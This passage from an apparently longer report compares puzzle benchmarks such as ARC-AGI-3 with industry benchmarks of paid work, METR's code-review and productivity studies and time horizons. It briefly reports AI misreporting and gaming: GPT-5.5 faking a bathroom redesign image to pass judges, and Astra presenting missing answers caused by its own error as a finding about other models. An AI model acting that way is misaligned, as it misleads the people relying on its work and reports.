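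The foundation's example only partly supports its conclusion that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. bp35 is also one of the games that most people couldn't finish. The example shows that a high score on one game doesn't reliably predict the score on another, which is reason enough to test on many games.

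Letting the player rehearse can also produce a misleading score. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to count every action from the first time a player sees a game, including those spent finding out how it works. *Kepler* (2026), which describes an agent for the benchmark, warns that its scores came from a final replay and aren't comparable with official ones. An agent that spends 30 actions learning a level with a 10-action baseline, then finishes it in 10, scores 100% if only the replay counts and 6% if all 40 actions count.

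### Winning for the wrong reason

Even an honest first attempt can succeed by accident. In the foundation's replays from May, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run failed.

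A tester who saw only the first level would have credited Opus 4.7 with understanding the game. This supports the foundation's decision to give later levels more weight, because a wrong theory is less likely to work across several levels that use the rules in different ways. It also suggests that testers should look at why a model passed. The model's written reasoning is useful for this, although it may not fully show how the model chose its moves.

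### What the foundation concluded about Astra

Astra's result is unlikely to be an accident. With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected otherwise, but now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It added that it was not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

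The foundation advertised scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human intelligence, then declined to treat 99.9% as a sign that AI had reached it. These positions are consistent. If general intelligence requires the ability to learn simple games, failing at them rules it out, while success leaves its other requirements untested. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The inference from failure is the weak point, because it assumes that a model able to learn the games would have scored well. OpenAI's experiment in July showed that this wasn't always true.

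Special practice could still explain Astra's success. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Dense practice should help less here than with the grid puzzles, because the held-out games mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public ones. Leading models also became much better at Earthborne Rangers around the same time, and few developers are likely to have trained for that. Both points suggest a real improvement in learning unfamiliar games, though practice on similar games may also have helped.

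### The ARC Prize results of December 2026

The foundation also runs a yearly contest with rules almost opposite to those of the official leaderboard. Teams may design a system specifically for the puzzles, and winners have to publish their code. The system has to run without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as Astra. For ARC-AGI-2, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a system gets four graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, with two attempts at each test grid.

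The 2026 results came out on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, a target no team had reached before. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but no one claimed that test's $700,000 grand prize.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how one of the leading systems works. It uses an open-source language model from the Qwen family. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model separately write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples, and another step inspects and revises their answers. For the games, the model tries out its guesses in short bursts of moves. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ones it has ruled out, so it doesn't depend on remembering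 its earlier reasoning. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. (Those are the best of its submissions on the public leaderboards, so they may be slightly flattering compared with the final scores on the private sets.)

Frieder credits many small improvements rather than any one idea. Some of them, such as fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto modest hardware, have nothing to do with reasoning. Others handle steps that a model must do for itself on the official leaderboard, such as deciding to keep a list of rejected rules. The contest scores are therefore good evidence that a small team can build a system that solves these puzzles cheaply, but they don't show how much of the ability comes from the language model. To find out, someone could run the same model on the same games under the standard harness, then try the complete system on games that look nothing like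 ARC's.

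## Industry benchmarks and performance at real work

The systems that win the ARC contest solve grid puzzles cheaply, but that matters to a bakery only if they can also handle its orders. Many people therefore put more trust in industry benchmarks, which take most of their items from exams or professional work. A test has *ecological validity* if its tasks and conditions resemble the work someone cares about. It has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast how well models will do that work.

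A test can have either without the other. Suppose the bakery's owner gives four models a mock morning of realistic orders and a set of logic puzzles about seating plans. She then uses each model for a month and counts its mistakes:

| Model | Mock orders | Logic puzzles | Mistakes per 100 real orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 2 |
| B | 99% | 75% | 5 |
| C | 97% | 60% | 9 |
| D | 99% | 40% | 14 |

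The mock orders resemble the job, but they are so easy that the scores are no guide to which model will make fewer mistakes. The puzzles look nothing like the job, yet they put the models in the right order. (Four models are too few to rely on, since puzzles with no connection to the work would match the order perfectly about once in 24 tries.)

### The case for testing paid work

Supporters of industry benchmarks argue that the surest way to find out whether AI can do paid work is to give it paid work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects for this reason. Each project has a brief and a price, and the price is evidence that somebody wanted the work done. Like the law firm's 200 contracts, the projects are a sample of the work rather than a sign of hidden ability, so interpreting the results doesn't require defining reasoning or intelligence,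 or knowing what goes on inside the model.

This argument is sound as long as the sample is fair and the judges want what a customer would want, but someone still has to decide which work to sample. GDPval starts from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake, because many jobs don't justify the price of a leading model. The paper's own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading. An estate agent and a chip designer would reasonably want different tests, so a single score for "economically valuable work" depends on whose work the benchmark samples.

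### Two tests of paid work

One of GDPval's tasks is to prepare a quote for a client from a price list, as an account manager at a medical equipment company would, following international health standards that the model must find online. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score in February 2026 was 74%, which counts both wins and ties. Judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71% but won only 50% of comparisons, so the gap between the two models was 3 percentage points with ties included and 10 without.

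Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 1932 in June. This rating comes from comparing models only with each other, so it can't show how often Fable 5 would match a professional.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields that freelancers had already completed for clients (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). For one project, a freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The typical project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very long ones raise the average to 29 hours. The *automation rate* is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a client would find the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

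The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. By July 2026 it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 achieved that rate with 38 of the 240 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 20 and GPT-5.5 with 15. Chance could easily explain the gap between the last two, but probably not Fable 5's lead.

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

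### Why the numbers are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both scores measure how often judges rate the model's work as at least equal to a professional's, so the scoring rules explain little of the gap.

Length is a more tempting explanation, because a longer job gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Yet within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. A third benchmark points the same way. APEX-Agents has tasks in banking, consulting and law that take people about two hours, far less than GDPval's seven, but its best score in February was only 30%. (Its makers revised tasks to make them harder for models, so it isn't a clean comparison.)

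The type of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index is mostly multimedia work, because its makers chose projects that judges could assess by looking or listening. Models are weaker at such work, and the tools may limit them further. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktops in the test, so models have to use less capable programs.

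So neither number is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do. GDPval's number would be too high for a video studio, and the Remote Labor Index's would be too low for an office that writes reports.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, whose projects people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the crude 3D model that came with it. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so ratings such as GDPval-AA's, which also rely on an AI judge, may be better at ranking models than at showing how good they are.

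### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified's tasks are realistic because they all come from real bug reports, but automatic tests grade the fixes. In the real projects, people called *maintainers* decide which changes to accept, or *merge*. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which were which.

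Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human fixes that the projects had actually merged. METR took this as a sign of how much reviewers' judgements vary, and adjusted for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 25% of a model's fixes, the adjusted rate is 37% (0.25/0.68). In METR's data, the adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' pass rate on the automatic tests and their acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24.

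METR gives the 24 points a standard error of 2.7, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 fixes. The true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. In the example, the gap would then be between 15 and 29 points. Its size is therefore less certain than METR's standard error implies, but there would still be a gap.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that nearly a quarter of the tasks have over-strict tests, which makes this assumption doubtful. But when METR had maintainers look at a small sample of failed fixes, the maintainers found good ones for only 1 of 27 tasks.

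The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected fix. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models may do much better.

### Did AI make developers faster?

METR's first productivity trial, in early 2025, measured how AI affected developers' speed, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

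At the time, leading models could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR suggests that the acceptance study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. To see how, suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Asking a model to do it and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the result is unusable, the developer starts again by hand. If half the results are usable, the average task takes 50 minutes, but if only a quarter are, it takes 65, which is slower than working without AI.

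METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers who had also been in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new participants the estimate was 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include the possibility of no effect, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because the trial missed much of the work where AI helps most. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some refused to take part, so METR decided to redesign the trial.

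The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about developers today. It is still a good example of a benchmark score misleading people, since METR and other experts had expected a speedup.

### Time horizons

A percentage on a coding test has no obvious meaning outside the test. METR's *time horizon* is an attempt to express ability in hours of human work instead. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

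probability of success = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> *H* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)).

Here σ is the S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses, *t* is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and β is 0.6, it should succeed on about 77% of tasks that take a person a quarter of that time and on 23% of those that take four times as long. Its success rate should be 80% on tasks that take a person about five and a half hours.

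*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, found the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November estimate does not yet show.

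The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stay level or rise slightly as tasks take people longer. Models can't yet reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean a model can do half of everything a person could do in 27 hours.

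It is also hard to measure how long people take to complete the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its first time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

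Even accurate times might not make good units of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Measuring ability in hours may not solve this, because going from one hour to two may take a much bigger improvement than going from 50 to 100, if a model that can plan for 50 hours needs little extra to keep going. Forecasters who extend the trend need hours to mean the same thing for long tasks as for short ones.

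### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own jobs because they know what good work looks like in them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI graded the work with the checklists it would use for an employee and counted a task as automated only if the work met every requirement.

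Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that made the work usable, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models, which someone who read only the polished report might have believed.

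In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

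The index could still be useful for choosing between an old model and a new one. It may not help much in choosing between leading models with nearly equal scores, just as exam marks don't help an employer much when all the candidates have top marks.

But Fable's 17-point lead is a rough estimate, because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which also consists of professional tasks, although they found it bad at software engineering. Which model is better apparently depends on the kind of work being tested.

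No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. In October it dropped a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Humanity's Last Exam had the same problem because it removed questions that models could answer. The remaining tasks fairly represent the work Epoch AI still needs people for, but they understate how much of its work AI can do.

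### What the tests leave out

Most tests of paid work begin with a complete set of instructions, but clients often don't know what to ask for. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by the data company Surge AI, includes a client called Anna who asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past August 2027, which a good accountant would have told her without being asked.

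Research has even less definite goals. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The test covered only one technique, but the result contrasts with the long time horizons that models have on software tasks with checkable answers.

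GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files a task needs, whereas an office worker has to find the right version among hundreds of files and remember what the company decided last year. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, although Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic these additions are. They consider supplying only the needed files less of a problem for freelance work, since freelancers usually get little background.

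These tests also leave out interaction with other people. The model gets one message and submits its work without asking questions or receiving a client's feedback on a draft.

Finally, an average score counts a spelling mistake the same as a ruinous one unless the benchmark's makers weight them differently. Suppose a model saves an accountant £50 on every tax return, but 2% of its returns contain an error that costs £3,000 to fix. The errors cost an average of £60 per return, so the accountant loses £10 per return even though 98% of the returns are correct. A model that made twice as many errors, each costing £300 to fix, would save the accountant £38 per return.

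### Whether the gap is narrowing

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that models are getting better at the messy parts too. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and Epoch AI now uses AI for some of the charts its staff used to make. Models have also become better at operating the ordinary software that many of the freelance projects require. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

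In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, who writes about AI in the workplace, judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They may also be harder to test for, since a wrong number is easier to detect with an answer key than poor judgement is. Mollick's definition also excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

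The tests are also improving. *DAYJOB* includes incomplete instructions, and the Remote Labor Index gives its agents stronger tools. More realistic tests may produce lower scores at first, as APEX-Agents did, even while models get better at the work. Brand and Burnham expect AI with higher scores on such tests to be more useful, but they think even a saturated test would mean that people spend more of their time delegating and checking, not that whole jobs disappear.

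METR's acceptance study is the best direct evidence on whether scores and real work are converging, and if anything, it suggests they are diverging. Over the five models, the share of fixes that maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR calls this weak evidence because the difference shrinks, and could easily be chance, when only the leading model at each date is counted. Repeating the study with late-2026 models, and letting them respond to the maintainers' comments, would be a much better test.

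## How to weigh puzzle tests against industry benchmarks

A developer's release table may now list a coding score, a rating for office work and a score on ARC-AGI-3. When these point in different directions, the reader has to decide how much weight each one deserves. The two kinds of test have different strengths:

| Criterion | Puzzle tests | Industry benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the construct | Designers state what a player needs, though "intelligence" overstates it | Clear for samples of real work, vague for "reasoning" |
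| Exposure to preparation | Items often private, but developers can practise on look-alikes | Items often public, and developers train on similar work anyway |
| Dependence on the harness | Very high for games, lower for grid puzzles | High for agents, lower for exam questions |
| Human comparison | Members of the public try the same items | Often missing, or limited to experts |
| Link to work | Mostly unknown | Direct for paid tasks, weak for exams |
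| Useful life | Years or months near zero, then a rapid rise | Usually one or two years, sometimes less |

Measuring one clearly defined ability matters more for some claims than for others. Fixing a bug in SWE-bench Pro takes both programming skill and an ability to guess a project's conventions, and a failure could come from either. This makes failures harder to interpret for someone studying reasoning, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants bugs fixed, because real bugs require the same mix of abilities.

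The ARC Prize Foundation keeps ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" puzzles off the internet, but it has to send them to whoever runs the model being tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, points out that developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, receive the puzzles through their own services, whereas open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually run on other companies' servers. Any leak would therefore help closed models more.

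Puzzle tests usually offer a better comparison with human performance. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. By contrast, few people could attempt every question in Humanity's Last Exam.

Puzzle tests are weakest at predicting how well a model will do at work. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's office tasks. It also beat Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, but Astra came out ahead with the developers' own settings. The ARC-AGI-3 ranking therefore matched the office-task ranking in only one of the two setups, which is no better than chance.

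### How long a benchmark stays useful

A benchmark can rank the leading models only while their scores are well above 0% and well below 100%. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on it with OpenAI's settings on September 2, just over five months later. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose more slowly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

ARC-AGI-3's useful life was even shorter than those dates suggest. According to ARC Prize, every leading model scored below 1% until GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9. The test therefore went from barely separating the leading models to being solved in eight weeks. SWE-bench Pro produced well-separated scores for most of its eight months, although about 30% of its tasks were broken. Its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, lasted 18 months, from August 2024 until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

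A test that is too easy for the best models may still separate the others. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

Makers of industry indexes replace ageing benchmarks, which keeps the indexes useful but makes old scores misleading when compared with new ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 on a version released soon afterwards, although the model hadn't got worse. For this reason, Raschka (2026) stores each version's scores separately in a public catalogue of models.

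### Where the two kinds disagree

The clearest disagreements involve open-weight models. Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index combines ten industry benchmarks. The newsletter The Code reproduces its results, which can be matched with ARC Prize's scores for the same models:

| Model | Weights | Industry index | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 | 90.0% |
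| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 51 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 50 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 47 | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 44 | 60.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 42 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Open | 36 | 61.3% |

Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is 3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the index and 32 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. The open model Qwen3.8-27B and the closed GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 52 on an earlier version of the index (Willison, 2026), but on ARC-AGI-2 they scored 42.4% and 59.6%.

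The two tests agree that some other pairs of models are close. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives the two models 40 and 41 on the index, and they scored 40.1% and 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The split also isn't strictly between open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts Grok 4.5, which is closed, only 5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the index in July, but Grok 4.5 was 40 points behind on ARC-AGI-2.

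Across the eight models in the table, the rank correlation between the index and ARC-AGI-2 is 0.73. Epoch AI found the same median correlation between pairs of benchmarks in general, so this much disagreement is typical. But almost all of the agreement comes from the gap between open and closed models. Among the five closed models, the correlation is only 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

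### How big the gap is

A 32-point gap on one scale isn't necessarily bigger than a 3-point gap on another, because the two scales use different units. Kimi K3's own results give a rough exchange rate. When testers set it to think less, its ARC-AGI-2 score falls from 60.4% to 12.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026), and its index score falls from 44 to 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is about 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-2 for each point on the index. At that rate, a 3-point gap on the index would correspond to about 10 points on ARC-AGI-2, leaving 22 to explain. (This assumes that thinking less weakens a model in the same way as being less capable, which may not be true.)

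Time is a better common unit for comparing gaps between models on the two kinds of test. The blogger scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the leading US models on the Artificial Analysis index. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6% in early December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025). Claude Opus 4.6, which was out by late March 2026, scored about 69%. US models therefore passed Kimi K3's score of 60.4% between those dates, four to seven months before Kimi K3 was released in July.

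scaling01 also calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That score came mostly from industry benchmarks, yet it agrees with ARC-AGI-2 rather than with the other industry index. So part of the disagreement is really between two selections of industry benchmarks. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

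### Narrow training, weaker ability or unequal conditions

One explanation is that the makers of open models train harder for industry benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, as one would expect if some developers had trained towards the public tests.

Kimi K3 doesn't fit this explanation very well. It came second on AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark that Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as fully private. It was rated 1547 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1495, a gap that on the usual scale means Kimi K3 would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. Because the questions are private, Moonshot AI can't have trained on them. The company may have trained on similar office work, but that would benefit customers who have office work to do.

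The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have trained their models heavily on grid puzzles. If closed developers did more of this than open ones, ARC-AGI-2 would exaggerate their lead. But closed models also do well on ARC-AGI-3, which uses a newer format. In October, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, only 6 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was 67 points below.

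Unequal test conditions may explain some of that 67-point gap, since changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Open models have a further disadvantage. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that bugs there can make a model worse without anyone noticing. Running the same model through several hosts would show how much this matters. On static grids, a bug would have to be serious to lower a score by 20 points.

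Kimi K3 was most likely somewhat less capable overall than its position on the Artificial Analysis index suggested, and unusually good at the work that index emphasises. This assessment may already be out of date. Willison reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. ARC Prize hasn't published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### An index with four abilities

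The two kinds of test disagree much more sharply when models are compared with people. The average tester solves about 60% of ARC-AGI-2, while highly educated people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models have scored below people on ARC-AGI-2 and above these non-experts on GPQA Diamond, so no single number can describe how such a model compares with a person.

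A version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2026 therefore gives every test taker four abilities. The test takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

*g* + (1 − *g*)σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*a*<sub>4</sub> − *d*),

where *g* is the score from guessing, each *a* is an ability, each *w* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and *d* is its difficulty.

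Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of −2, and a model has the reverse. On a puzzle test of difficulty 0 that depends only on puzzle ability, and where guessing earns nothing, the person should score 88% and the model 12%. On a science test that depends only on science ability but is otherwise the same, their scores should be reversed.

The researchers fitted this formula to real scores and named each of the four abilities based on the benchmarks that depend on it most. Those benchmarks are ARC-AGI-1 and 2 and a visual puzzle test for "fluid intelligence", GPQA and FrontierMath for scientific knowledge and reasoning, SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index for agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests for the fourth ability. By late August, the best models were above every human group on science. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed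 the average person but not the experts, and would reach expert level in spring 2027 if the trend continued.

This approach predicts missing scores much better than a single index, which supports the view that puzzle tests measure something partly separate. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions the program kept finding two different sets of abilities. One of those assumptions was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything. No expert group had a score on any of the three puzzle tests that define fluid intelligence, so the experts' lead there depends largely on that assumption. In four of the ten runs, the best models were still below the average person. Asking a few dozen chemists to solve ARC puzzles would improve the forecast more than testing another model.

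### Whether ARC-AGI gave early warning of reasoning models

ARC Prize credits ARC-AGI with detecting the arrival of reasoning models. The main evidence is that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 on December 20, 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The best GPT models had gone from 0% to 5% in the previous four years. Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

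Chollet was right that something important had changed, but industry benchmarks had shown it sooner. OpenAI released o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and it set records on several of the benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*. scaling01 also dates the break in the trend to that quarter. The day OpenAI announced o3, it also reported that the model had made an equally large jump on FrontierMath.

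Later tests of o3 also gave lower scores than both of its headline results. The released version scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, and Epoch AI measured a much lower score on FrontierMath. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 isn't surprising, since the preview version cost about $200 per puzzle and the released one cost 50 cents. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had also trained the preview on the public ARC puzzles.

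ARC-AGI-1 scores were also slow to reflect the progress of the next important reasoning model. In January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores on industry benchmarks but scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI made the change unusually easy to see. A coding score that rises from 50% to 60% could come from more training data, a better harness or many small improvements. ARC-AGI scores stayed near zero for years while models grew enormously, so their sudden rise is harder to explain that way. The o3 result therefore strongly confirmed that there was a new method, but it wasn't the first sign of it.

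### How much a high score should change your mind

Suppose a developer announces a model with a very high score on a well-known benchmark. The model may have improved broadly, or the developer may have prepared it for this kind of test. Suppose also that a reader considered these two explanations equally likely before seeing the score.

A score this high would be 60% likely after a broad gain and 50% likely after targeted preparation. Because the score is only 1.2 times as likely after a broad gain, the reader should raise the probability of a broad gain from 50% to just 55%.

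Now suppose the model gets an equally high score on a fresh held-out test with a new form. This is still 60% likely if the model has improved broadly, but only 5% likely if it was prepared for the old test. The score is therefore 12 times as likely under a broad gain, which raises the probability of a broad gain from 50% to 92%.

| Probability of a broad gain before the test | After a high score on the familiar test | After a high score on the fresh test |
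|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% | 92% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% |

A score is stronger evidence of a broad gain in capability when a model would be unlikely to reach it without one. That depends on whether developers can prepare for the test as well as on how hard it is, so a fairly easy test they can't prepare for can be stronger evidence than a very hard one they can prepare for.

The calculation also shows how much secrecy matters. If there is a 10% chance that the fresh test leaked, and targeted preparation for a leaked test produces a high score 50% of the time, then preparation produces a high score 9.5% of the time overall instead of 5%. The reader who started at 50% should now end up at 86%.

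A low score on the fresh test should count against a broad gain, but less strongly than a high score counts for one, since the model could have improved and still failed because of the harness. A low score would be 40% likely after a broad gain and 95% likely after targeted preparation, so it lowers the probability of a broad gain from 50% to 30%.

### A procedure

Suppose an office uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write reports from its files and is considering a switch to Kimi K3.

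1. **State the claim.** "Kimi K3 would write our reports as well as Sol does" needs different evidence from "Kimi K3 is as capable as Sol". The office only needs the claim about reports, so the ARC-AGI-2 gap isn't a reason to reject the switch.
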